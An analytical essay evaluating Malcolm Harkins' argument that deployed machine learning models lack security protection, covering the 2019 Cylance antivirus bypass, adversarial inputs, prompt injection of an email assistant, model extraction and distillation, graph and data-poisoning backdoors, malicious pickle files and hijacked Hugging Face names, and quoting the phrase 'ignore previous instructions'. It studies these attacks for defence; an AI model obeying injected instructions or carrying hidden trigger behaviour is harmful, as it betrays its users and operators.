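# Malcolm Harkins on machine learning models as an unprotected attack surface

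## Who Malcolm Harkins is and the 2019 attack behind the argument

Malcolm Harkins is the chief security and trust officer of HiddenLayer, which sells software for protecting machine learning models from attack. He argues that companies now depend on these models for revenue and important operations, but that their existing security tools do not protect the models because those tools were built for networks, devices and ordinary software. In a podcast interview with the software security firm ReversingLabs (2025), Harkins said that a company that gains a lot from a model also stands to lose a lot when someone tampers with it, so it should guard the model as it would a sensitive database or a factory system.

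A machine learning model is a program whose behavior comes mostly from numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts using many examples. A deployed model is a trained model that an organization has put to use. Predictive AI models classify things or make predictions, as when a bank's fraud detector scores a payment or an antivirus model scores a file. Generative AI models, such as chatbots, produce text or images. Harkins' argument covers both kinds.

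A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can try to get into it or influence it. For an office network, that includes the login page, the laptops and the mail server. A deployed model adds the inputs people send it, the answers it returns, the file that stores it and the data used to train it. An attacker can sometimes use these points without breaking into anything. For example, someone who is allowed to send files to a model can send one designed to cause a wrong answer, and the software around the model will still run as written.

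### From Intel to Cylance

Harkins spent 24 years at the chipmaker Intel, the first ten in business and finance roles. In late 2001, after the Code Red and Nimda computer worms and the September 11 attacks, Harkins began running Intel's IT security and business continuity, and later became its first chief security and privacy officer.

Harkins' finance background matters because the argument about AI relies on the financial reporting concept of material risk, meaning a risk large enough that a reasonable investor would want to know about it. Harkins told ReversingLabs that the goal at Intel was "no material or significant event". In February 2010 Intel disclosed a cyber incident in its financial filings, which few companies did at the time. By Harkins' account, the disclosure came after Harkins took the matter to the company's general counsel.

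In 2015 Harkins joined Cylance as chief security and trust officer. Cylance was a young company whose antivirus software relied on machine learning, and the job included overseeing the product's security. Harkins left in 2019, a few months after BlackBerry bought Cylance, later worked at the security company Epiphany Systems, and joined HiddenLayer in October 2023.

### The 2017 Senate testimony

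On March 22, 2017, Harkins testified for Cylance before the US Senate's commerce committee, at a hearing on emerging technologies and cybersecurity. In *Written Statement for the Record of Malcolm Harkins*, Harkins (2017) presented AI almost entirely as a defense. Traditional antivirus recognizes malicious files by signatures, which identify malware that has already hit somebody. CylancePROTECT, the company's main product, could judge files that nobody had seen before and stop the malicious ones before they ran. Harkins called this protection "future-proof" and thought real prevention was possible for 99 percent or more of the risks.

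Harkins acknowledged that new technologies, including AI, could cause harm if their makers designed them badly, but the harm described was always malicious code running on a device. Neither the written statement nor the opening remarks to the senators mentioned attacks on AI models themselves.

Another witness, Steve Grobman, chief technology officer of Intel's security business, did warn of "machine learning poisoning", according to the printed record of the hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Promises and Perils of Emerging Technologies for Cybersecurity* (2018). He also pointed out that attackers find ways round every new defense once enough people use it. Senator Ted Cruz then asked about an attacker who quietly alters the data an AI system uses to make decisions. Grobman replied that defenders had to work out in advance how attackers would poison their models. Harkins suggested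 ordinary controls: keeping malicious code off the database, authenticating the people who can change it, checking the data's integrity afterwards, and perhaps using a blockchain for critical data.

This answer is sensible enough for protecting a database, but it treats general security tools as sufficient for an AI system, which is close to the opposite of what Harkins argues now. In 2025 he told ReversingLabs that people at Cylance "always knew" traditional controls did not directly protect the models, but thought their own testing was a reasonable precaution while nobody was carrying out such attacks. They may well have known, but when Harkins offered senators a future-proof product in 2017, he did not warn them that the models lacked this protection.

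### The Cylance bypass

CylancePROTECT scored program files before they ran, from -1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the most harmless. The software converted properties of each file, such as its structure and the text inside it, into about 7,000 numbers, which a neural network used to compute the score. A separate mechanism could override the result for files that closely resembled certain known programs, probably because the model had been raising false alarms about them. Customers liked the idea that such a model could keep catching new malware without constant updates. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, said in Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) that the company retrained the model only about every six months.

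On July 18, 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, published a way to bypass it. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains how they reverse engineered the product and found that its model relied heavily on features that are easy to add to a file, and strongly favored those typical of one popular, legitimate program. So they attached harmless material from that program to malicious files. The malicious code was unchanged and still worked, but the scores rose sharply. A slightly modified copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, went from -852 to 999.

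The trick worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019. On a larger set of 384 malicious files, it worked about 84 percent of the time, and almost 89 percent after some refinement. Ashkenazy and Zini also ran altered files on machines with Cylance installed to see whether another part of the product would catch the malware as it ran, and none did.

In Cylance's internal tests, the success rate was lower, at 50 percent. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that figure. The advisory comes from the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps coordinate the handling of software flaws. The group thought the difference between the two figures mattered little, because at either rate an attacker would need little effort or skill.

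Skylight had gone to the press before telling Cylance, and Loeb (2019) criticized the firm for skipping the usual private warning in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. SC Media reported that Cylance objected to the label "universal bypass". In a blog post quoted in TechBeacon's *When machine learning is hacked*, the company said the flaw misled its model only "in limited circumstances". Permeh conceded to Vice that the model, in learning what good files look like, might have "overestimated the goodness" of some attributes.

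On July 21, three days after publication, Cylance sent its customers an automatic patch. The company had added checks for tampering to the part of the software that reads files, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance called the problem "fully remediated".

The CERT Coordination Center was less confident in the patch. It expected the patch to stop the published bypass and make similar ones harder to find. But it saw the flaw as one case of a common weakness in machine learning, and thought the features still in the model "almost certainly" left an attacker enough to find another bypass. On September 7, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on Cylance's home edition, but said it had been unable to check the fix to the enterprise edition.

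Skylight and the CERT Coordination Center both advised using machine learning for unfamiliar threats while keeping signatures and hand-written rules. Permeh told Vice that CylancePROTECT already had signatures and rules, but that the AI took precedence over them. On this reading, Cylance trusted its model too much relative to older methods. That doesn't quite fit Harkins' use of the case to show that models need a new kind of protection, though a company could reasonably add that protection and also give older methods more weight.

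### Harkins' version and the researchers' version

Harkins described the attack in stronger terms, telling ReversingLabs that HiddenLayer was "born basically out of a breach of artificial intelligence". Harkins said "threat actors" had interacted with Cylance's model and carried out an inference attack, which means learning about a model from its outputs. According to Harkins, they inferred the model's weights this way, did "some reverse engineering", and then built and published their bypass.

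Skylight describes a different order of events. Ashkenazy and Zini began with the product's log, which displayed the scores. They then reverse-engineered the software, with some help from patents and public talks, and found the model among the files that Cylance shipped to every customer. They got the product's scoring engine running on its own so they could test any file, and later read parts of the model's data directly. They didn't need to infer the weights from the model's outputs because the weights were already on their computer.

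So the bypass relied on both reverse engineering and querying, but mainly on reverse engineering. By taking the product apart, the researchers gained access to the model and learned where it might be biased. They then queried it to check their guesses, using a private copy rather than a service that Cylance ran and could monitor. Harkins also claims that runtime protection, software that monitors a model's inputs and outputs in use, would have let Cylance detect and prevent the whole event. Such software might have flagged a doctored file on a customer's laptop, but it is hard to see how it could have detected two people experimenting on their own machine in Sydney.

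"Breach" is also a stretch, because the word usually means that someone got into a system or took data without permission, and none of the 2019 accounts describes an intrusion into Cylance's network or a customer's. "Threat actors" doesn't fit either, since security people mostly use it for criminals and hostile states, and the two researchers published under their own names. Harkins refers listeners to the case study in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US nonprofit MITRE maintains. PromptRiskDB's copy of that entry, *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, carries the label "exercise". AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities that draws on the same case study, classifies the attack as an adversarial example, which is an input altered so that a model gives the answer the attacker wants.

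There is no documented criminal use of the bypass. Skylight, Vice and the CERT Coordination Center report none, and Harkins does not claim any. Criminals had the opportunity, because Skylight released the exact material it had used in September 2019, when, by Skylight's account, the home edition was still exposed. If they did use the bypass successfully, the antivirus would not have reported it. The damage Harkins describes is the loss of customers' trust, some lost renewals and the "significant amount of resources" that BlackBerry spent on the repair. Harkins gives no figures and is the only source for these losses.

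The case supports Harkins's argument even without the stronger wording. Two outsiders who wrote that "we are not AI experts" defeated a leading security product by attacking its model. If a company that specialized in both AI and security could miss a weakness like this one, a bank or a hospital could too. The evidence is limited, because the case involves researchers rather than criminals and only one product, which had an unusual design.

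### HiddenLayer

By Harkins' account, HiddenLayer's founders were the threat researchers and data scientists at Cylance who spent months fixing the flaw. Afterwards they began thinking about a product modeled on endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches laptops and servers for signs of attack and helps stop it. They reasoned that if companies already understood the need for EDR, they might understand the need for something similar for AI. HiddenLayer announced itself in 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT.

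The language of the argument predates HiddenLayer. Skylight wrote in 2019 that AI-based products offered "a new and unique attack surface", and Ashkenazy said much the same to Vice. In October 2022 Harkins also described a "new attack surface", in a statement as a satisfied HiddenLayer customer. Harkins later told ReversingLabs about advising the company's founders from the start, so the 2022 statement came from an adviser as well as a customer.

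Harkins has been an executive at HiddenLayer since October 2023. The company sells runtime protection, automated attack testing, and scanners that inspect models for malicious code or tampering. These are largely the things Harkins tells companies they lack, so HiddenLayer can expect to sell more of them as he persuades more companies.

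## Four ways to attack a deployed model

Harkins has published two lists of attacks that companies should prepare for. The earlier list is in *Traditional Cybersecurity Controls DO NOT STOP Attacks Against AI*, published in November 2024 on the website of the RSA Conference, a large security trade event. It includes data poisoning (tampering with training data), model inversion (recovering private training data from a model's outputs), adversarial attacks (altering inputs to cause wrong answers) and model extraction (copying a model by querying it).

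In a later article from ReversingLabs, Harkins sorted the threats into three groups. The first was attacks on models, through poisoning, evasion and theft. The second was malicious inputs, which included prompt injection and code injection. The third was attacks on files in the AI supply chain, which covered running code, delivering malware and "lateral movement", or going from one compromised machine to others on the same network. He no longer listed inversion, and he added prompt injection and malicious files. The later list suits generative AI better and includes attacks that look much more like ordinary hacking.

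### Adversarial inputs and prompt injection

An attacker who wants to use an adversarial input must be able to send data to the model, and having a copy of the model or seeing its scores helps a great deal. The input causes the model to give a wrong answer when that benefits the attacker. A fraud detector might let a fraudulent payment through, or, in an example from Harkins' article, a security camera might mistake an intruder for a harmless object.

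The changes can be very small, and a linear classifier shows why. Suppose a model looks at 10,000 features of a file, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "harmless" and a negative one means "malicious". The average absolute weight is 0.01, so no single feature matters much. The attacker changes every feature by 0.05, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and together they move it by

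10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5.

A file that scored -3 now scores 2 and passes. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If all the weights had the same absolute size, they would typically move the score by only about 0.05, a hundredth as much. So a model can be robust to random noise and still fail against someone who knows which way to change the input.

Neural networks often behave roughly linearly when their inputs change slightly. An attacker who has the model can calculate which way to push each feature. An attacker without the model can send many slightly different inputs and watch how the answers change, or train a substitute model and attack that. Program files are harder to alter because careless changes stop the program from working. The researchers who bypassed Cylance avoided this problem by only adding material, in large amounts. An attack on an antivirus model needn't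 be subtle if no person inspects the file, although Harkins' article describes adversarial examples as "subtly altered" inputs.

Prompt injection does something similar to language models, using ordinary sentences. Suppose a company's assistant summarizes incoming email. A stranger sends a message telling the assistant to include details from other people's messages. The assistant may follow the instruction, even though it didn't come from the company.

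This can happen because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments). Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give their own instructions priority. The training makes the model tend to follow that priority, but no separate software enforces it, so a cleverly worded email can sometimes override the developer's instructions.

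Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it interprets the email by the same process as its instructions.

The attacker doesn't need an account on the system, only a way to get text to the model, such as through a web page or a job application. What the attacker gains depends on what the model can do. An assistant that only writes summaries can mislead its reader, while one that can send email or run code might do so for the attacker.

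The NSA, CISA and FBI, the US agencies responsible for signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal policing, reported a recent attempt in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They wrote that the Chinese company MiniMax had used prompt injections on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to try to make it believe it was a MiniMax product. They did not report whether this worked. They also used the term "prompt injections" loosely, since MiniMax was using the tool itself, not planting text for somebody else's assistant to read. The agencies' main concern was the copying of American models.

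### Model theft

A thief can copy a model by taking its files, which is easy when a company ships them to every customer, as Cylance did. When the model runs on the owner's servers, the thief can instead send it queries and learn from the answers. Harkins stressed to ReversingLabs that an ordinary user can do this without a privileged account.

For a very simple model, the copy can be exact. Take a linear model with three inputs, three weights and a constant called the bias:

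score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The thief wants four unknown numbers, the bias b and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. Setting all the inputs to zero makes the score equal to b. Setting x₁ to 1 and the others to zero gives b + w₁, and doing the same for x₂ and x₃ gives b + w₂ and b + w₃. If the four answers are 2, 5, 1 and 2.5, the bias is 2 and the weights are 3, -1 and 0.5. Other queries would also work, provided they produce four independent equations. The owner can make this harder by rounding the scores or returning only "yes" or "no". The thief then needs more queries and may get only an approximation.

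This method doesn't work on a large language model. Such a model may have hundreds of billions of weights, and its many layers combine them in ways that don't produce simple equations. Different sets of weights can also give the same answers, and the service usually returns text, not raw scores. So instead of recovering the weights, an attacker collects a large number of answers and trains another model to produce similar ones, which is called distillation. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can use distillation to gain some of a model's abilities without paying the full cost of developing them.

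In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of running distillation attacks on its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. A single request could look harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

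In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI named the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. On September 30, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

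The public evidence is weaker than the accusations. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI had offered no hard evidence of Moonshot's involvement. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers had already complained in July about a lack of evidence for US claims about Kimi K3. Anthropic said it identified the culprits partly by matching internet addresses and request details to particular companies and their staff, but outsiders can't check those records.

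The agencies' advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025.

Some copying very probably happened, since the technique works and any customer can attempt it. It is much less clear how far the Chinese models depend on it. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, but showing that copying happened would not be enough to support that claim.

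A copy also lets an attacker try out adversarial inputs without the owner seeing the failed attempts, as happened with Cylance.

Model inversion uses the same kind of access to extract information about the training data. Suppose a face recognition model returns a confidence score for each person it was trained to recognize. An attacker can start with a blank image, change it slightly many times and keep the changes that raise one person's score. The image may come to resemble that person. This works best when each of the model's categories represents one person, because otherwise the result tends to be a blurry average. Language models can leak private data more directly, by repeating passages they memorized in training.

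### Data poisoning and backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Harkins gave ReversingLabs two examples. In one, a model that reliably recognizes German Shepherds starts labeling them Pomeranians. In the other, a video system stops detecting a person who holds up a mug. Harkins then imagined smugglers and terrorists using such backdoors to get past border controls.

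Both examples come from HiddenLayer's own research, and neither involves poisoned data. The researchers created a backdoor by editing the computational graph of a finished model, whereas data poisoning builds one into the model's weights during training. The graph is the sequence of operations that turns an input into an answer, and some file formats store it with the weights. HiddenLayer (2024) announced the technique as ShadowLogic on October 10, 2024.

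The attacker must be able to alter the model file before the victim uses it, but doesn't need training data and doesn't have to retrain the model. According to HiddenLayer, the attacker adds a branch to the model's computational graph that checks for a trigger and replaces the model's usual answer only when the trigger is present. In one test, the trigger was a red square in the corner of a photograph. The altered model labeled all eleven marked photographs as a tench, a kind of fish, and labeled the unmarked versions correctly.

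In the dog example, the trigger is the model's own answer. Whenever the model classifies a photograph as "German shepherd", the added operations change the answer to "Pomeranian". HiddenLayer presents this as the less conspicuous attack because the photograph needs no mark, but anyone who tested the model on a few German shepherds would notice. The mug is a better trigger for an attacker because the altered video model drops the person only when it detects a person and a cup in the same scene, and a tester could easily fail to try that combination.

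In *Persistent Backdoors*, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) compared the two kinds of backdoor for HiddenLayer. They used a small model that decides whether a camera image contains a person, again with a red square as the trigger. The graph backdoor worked on every test image, both before and after they fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on clean data. Fine-tuning changes the weights but not the graph. The backdoor from poisoned data worked on 74 percent of the images at first and 36 percent after fine-tuning. The original model, which had no backdoor, also got 36 percent on this measure, so fine-tuning appears to have removed the poisoned backdoor completely.

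HiddenLayer called ShadowLogic novel, though academic researchers had shown by 2023 that a backdoor in a network's architecture could survive retraining. Harkins went too far in calling these backdoors "undetectable". The added branches are visible in HiddenLayer's own diagrams of the altered models, and Ring and Divyanshu write that the company's scanner can find them. But a company that only measures a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs would probably miss the backdoor.

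Poisoning suits an attacker who can't access the model file, because language models learn from huge amounts of public web text, which anyone can publish. Researchers used to describe the attacker's task as controlling some percentage of that text, which suggested that larger models would be safer because they train on more of it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many documents an attacker needs to poison a model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed immediately by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but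 100 documents were too few. The largest models trained on over twenty times more clean text than the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training data.

Almost anyone could produce 250 web pages, though an attacker must also get them into the training data. The attack in this experiment would gain an attacker little, because a model that produces gibberish is little more than a nuisance. In separate fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues taught models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text weakened one of their backdoors, but they did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant.

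Adding clean data to a training set can also bring out a hidden behavior. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The model fine-tuned on the combined lists answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

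The likely reason is that the poisoned examples always combine the name with the number task, so training can't separate their effects and mostly links German to the task. The clean examples show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simplified formula for L, the fraction of the hidden trait that the model shows when it meets the trigger:

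L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, L is about 3 percent without clean data. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, L rises to about 76 percent.

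The same thing happened with a small image classifier. The researchers put a white patch on some handwritten digits and labeled them all as 7. At first the patch made the classifier mistake other digits for a 7 only 9.8 percent of the time, but this rose to 60.5 percent once the researchers added clean images. Apart from this classifier, they tested only two small language models, and only in fine-tuning, so the effect may differ when a company trains a large model from scratch. Still, a suspicious batch of data may look harmless to someone who checks it by training on it separately, but cause harm once it is combined with the rest of the data.

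### Malicious model files

Companies often download a model from a public repository such as Hugging Face instead of training their own. The file can contain malicious code that runs on the computer that loads it, even if the model works perfectly.

The best-known danger is pickle, a Python format for saving objects to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include calls to named functions, which some complicated objects need. Python's standard loader follows the instructions without checking whether they are safe, so an attacker can add one that starts a program of their choice. The program runs while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model, and has the same access as the person or service that loaded the file. That may include company data and passwords for cloud accounts.

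Hugging Face's Safetensors format removes this danger by storing only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them, with no instructions to run. A Safetensors file can still hold weights that carry a backdoor from poisoned training data, and some models come with separate program files that can be malicious. Formats that store a computational graph can also carry a backdoor in the graph itself. Ring and Divyanshu put their graph backdoor into ONNX, which is widely regarded as safe because loading it doesn't normally run arbitrary code.

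Paul Roberts, who interviewed Harkins for ReversingLabs, said that pickle files were "still hugely popular" even though Hugging Face had been open about the format's insecurity. He added that his company's researchers had found a gap in Picklescan, a tool that checks pickle files.

HiddenLayer writes that people have used malicious code in models in real attacks, to open remote connections to victims' machines and to install hacking tools. Its ShadowLogic post doesn't name any victims or say how many such models there were. Harkins relies on a HiddenLayer survey, not a count of malicious files, for how often this happens to companies.

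Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested an attack that reuses the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts. Software often fetches a model from Hugging Face by the author's name and the model's name. When an author deleted their account, anyone could register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. If the author had transferred the model to a new owner before deleting the account, Hugging Face redirected requests to the new address, so users might not notice the change. Once somebody registered the old name, the redirect stopped and those users received the newcomer's model.

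The researchers looked for abandoned names among the models that Google and Microsoft offered on their cloud platforms. They registered some of these names and uploaded models containing code that would connect back to their own computers. When they deployed the models, the code ran on both Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. On Google's platform, it gave them access to a container, an isolated environment with limited permissions. On Microsoft's, it gave them the permissions of the service running the model, which an attacker could use as a foothold in a customer's cloud account.

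Unit 42 removed the malicious code afterwards and reported the problem to the companies. After hearing about it in February 2025, Google began checking daily for models whose authors had disappeared. The researchers reported no criminal use of the trick, but they found thousands of open-source projects that relied on names anyone could claim.

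## The claim that existing security leaves models unprotected

Attacks on models work, but a company with good security might already be stopping them. Harkins thinks not. His argument has four premises:

1. Companies depend on their models, so an attack on one can do serious harm.
2. Attackers have workable ways to attack models.
3. The security tools that companies already own do not stop these attacks.
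4. Companies cannot see most attacks on their models, so a lack of known incidents should not reassure them.

The second premise is well supported. The first is mostly right, but Harkins is too quick to infer that losing a valuable model would cause material harm. "If I'm getting material benefit and it's compromised, it's material risk," he told ReversingLabs. Later in the interview he gave a counterexample. In 2010 a faulty update from the antivirus maker McAfee disabled 26,562 of Intel's computers within seconds, about a quarter of those used by its office workers. Harkins said Intel suffered no material harm, because it had prepared for such a failure. Similarly, a company that can switch to manual review for a week may lose a valuable model without material harm.

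The third and fourth premises are more contentious.

### The controls matrix

Harkins supports the third premise with a spreadsheet. He rated each of roughly the "top 25" enterprise security tools, including code scanners, threat intelligence and systems that collect security logs, against the known attacks on AI models. Red means the tool's makers did not design it for the attack. Yellow means indirect protection, or partial coverage in some circumstances. Green means they designed it to control the risk. Harkins called the result "a sea of red with a little bit of yellow", and ReversingLabs reported that it contained no green.

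Harkins does not appear to have published the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check which tools earned a yellow or why. In the podcast, green meant that a tool was designed for the risk, but the ReversingLabs article describes green controls as "sufficient". If green means designed for the risk, the lack of green is almost automatic, because nobody designs a tool for attacks they aren't thinking about. A tool without a green rating might still stop some of those attacks. The lack of green is more informative if it means that no tool is sufficient, but that is a harsh test, because few security tools are sufficient on their own against ordinary attacks either, which is why companies use several.

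Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI* presents a comparable table, the *AI Defense Matrix*, which he built with Sounil Yu. It sets eight kinds of AI asset against the standard functions of a security program, such as protection and detection. The row for platforms that run AI has specialized entries for those two functions, but the entries for response and recovery are "Generic container IR" (incident response) and "Generic platform restore", meaning that ordinary methods will do. MITRE's *SAFE-AI* framework likewise starts from general US government security standards and selects controls that fit AI threats.

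Harkins' best example is the web application firewall, which inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look like known attacks, such as a search term containing database commands. A prompt injection in ordinary English contains no suspicious code for the firewall to match. One sent to an email assistant arrives through the mail server, so a firewall in front of the website may never inspect it.

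Harkins acknowledged that some vendors are extending these firewalls to cover prompt injection, but he expects them to catch only the "simple commodity" attacks. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave a reason for this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*: a filter can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker has endless ways to reword it. So yellow seems a fair rating. But David C also told readers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection, a warning that applies to new AI security tools as much as to old firewalls.

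In public Harkins often puts the claim more strongly. "The $300 billion we spend on information security does not protect AI models," he said in SiliconANGLE's *Bad code, malicious models and rogue agents* (2025). Five months earlier the figure was $226 billion. We can learn little from either figure about which attacks the spending prevents.

His article for the RSA Conference is more careful, though its title puts "DO NOT STOP" in capitals. Harkins calls firewalls, encryption, access control and monitoring "essential as a first line of defense". He says access control ensures that only authorized people and applications can interact with a model, and encryption protects the data it handles. In this version, ordinary security is necessary but insufficient. HiddenLayer takes the same position in its own material. This position is much easier to defend than the slogan, and it contradicts the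 slogan, since a control that keeps strangers away from a model does protect it.

### The case for ordinary security

Unlike Harkins, some security researchers would emphasize infrastructure over the models themselves. Hillai Ben Sasson of the cloud security company Wiz said at the Black Hat conference in August 2025 that "AI security is first and foremost infrastructure security." Wiz had found a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which lets isolated software environments use Nvidia's chips. SiliconANGLE reported that attackers could potentially have used the flaw to access or manipulate customers' data and proprietary models in 37 percent of cloud environments. The attack would not have required an adversarial input, and Nvidia fixed the flaw with an ordinary software update. Wiz sells protection for cloud infrastructure, so Ben Sasson's view, like that of Harkins at HiddenLayer, suits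 his employer's business.

Rockie Brockway of TrustedSec, a security consultancy, goes further in *Inheriting the Receipts* (2026), arguing that AI "does not require a new security paradigm" and that the main change is speed. Companies can give an AI agent its own identity with narrow, short-lived permissions, as they should for an employee. They can check prompts for confidential data before sending them to a provider, log the model's answers alongside their other security records, and add prompt injection to their incident response plans.

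Part of this dispute is about labels. Brockway wants companies to log prompts and raise an alert when someone tries to get around a model's rules, which Harkins would call AI-specific monitoring. Brockway also proposes a gateway that inspects AI traffic and a record of who authorized each action an agent takes, and concedes that some such controls "did not need to exist" before agents. They differ more clearly about money. Brockway thinks companies shouldn't need a new budget line, while Harkins told ReversingLabs that when an AI project gets $25 million, some of it should go to managing cyber risk. Brockway writes mainly about assistants and agents, so his article offers little to a bank worried that criminals will disguise payments to fool its fraud detector.

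Ordinary security controls help more against some attacks than others. Access control makes it harder to steal a model's files, edit its training data or plant a backdoor in it. It can also limit the damage from prompt injection, because an assistant without permission to send email can't forward private messages to a stranger. It does little to stop an authorized customer from submitting an adversarial input, or to keep poisoned text on public websites out of the training data a developer later collects.

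Rate limits, which cap the number of queries an account can make, slow model extraction and the trial-and-error search for adversarial inputs. Attackers can get around them by opening more accounts. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic described averaged only about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, and a per-account limit strict enough to stop that would annoy legitimate customers. Rate limits also don't help once an attacker has a private copy of the model, as the researchers who bypassed Cylance had.

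EDR is most useful against malicious model files. Code hidden in a file has to do something on the computer that loads it, such as start a program or connect to the attacker's server. EDR may detect this activity without inspecting the model itself. The attacks Harkins lists against files in the AI supply chain are the kind that endpoint and network tools are designed to catch. These tools can miss them, but a plain red rating would be hard to justify. EDR is much less likely to detect a wrong answer from a model, because the software around the model is running normally.

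IBM's annual breach study gives the infrastructure view some support. IBM (2026) surveyed 602 organizations that had suffered a data breach. Among breaches that targeted AI models or applications, the most common causes were compromised applications, plug-ins or programming interfaces and badly configured cloud services, at 27 percent each. Joos (2026) reports in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* that it made almost no difference whether a company ran an open-source or a proprietary model.

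ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* adds that only 40 percent of organizations used any access controls on their AI models. So even if the controls made no difference, about 60 percent of the victims would have lacked them. The 92 percent in that headline is higher, which suggests that access controls help, but it refers to "proper" controls, and companies that have those probably take other precautions too.

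"Unprotected" is therefore too strong a word for most companies. In a survey for Darktrace's *The Attack Surface*, only 4 percent of respondents said their organization had no controls against the risks of generative AI. Sixty percent restricted access by identity or role, and 54 percent used tools to prevent data leaks. Fewer had the kind of protection that Harkins is talking about, with 42 percent monitoring their models and 34 percent filtering prompts or otherwise controlling inputs and outputs.

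### The comparison with early network security

Harkins thinks companies are repeating an old mistake. He says most people thought of computer attacks as a nuisance before the Code Red and Nimda worms. Afterward, Intel's chairman Andy Grove began pressing executives hard about the risk of systems going down.

His most vivid comparison is with email attachments. A PDF goes through perhaps half a dozen scans, at the gateway, on the network and on the employee's computer, before it opens. Yet companies download a model from a public repository and build important products on it without, according to Harkins, scanning it at all. He gives no figures for how many companies do this, but the comparison is a good one because a model file can also carry malicious code, and scanning either kind of file before opening it is a sensible precaution.

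His comparison with dwell time works less well. Ten or fifteen years ago, Harkins says, attackers often stayed in a network for hundreds of days before anyone noticed, and the time fell once companies bought better tools. He expects the same problem in AI, where even an unimportant model can give attackers a long-term route into other systems. That could happen with a backdoor or a malicious file, but an adversarial input leaves nothing behind in the model after producing the wrong answer. The fraud detector may stay vulnerable to such inputs for years without an intruder being present in the system.

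Harkins also says that security has always lagged behind new technology, and he presents HiddenLayer as the exception because it launched some months before ChatGPT. *RSAC 2025 Takeaways* (Pearcy, 2025), a HiddenLayer post that draws on Harkins' reflections, describes a narrowing gap between innovation and protection. These claims hold only for the chatbot boom. By Harkins' account, Intel had a data science team around 2006 and Cylance launched in 2012, so HiddenLayer was at least ten years late for predictive AI.

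The comparison fails most clearly on repairs. About a month before the Code Red worm spread, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited, and patched servers were safe from it. A model has no single faulty line of code to correct. A bank can retrain its fraud detector on the payments that fooled it, but then has to check that the new version hasn't become worse at catching other fraud, and criminals can search for another weakness. Harkins himself calls repairing a model "massively different" from patching a device.

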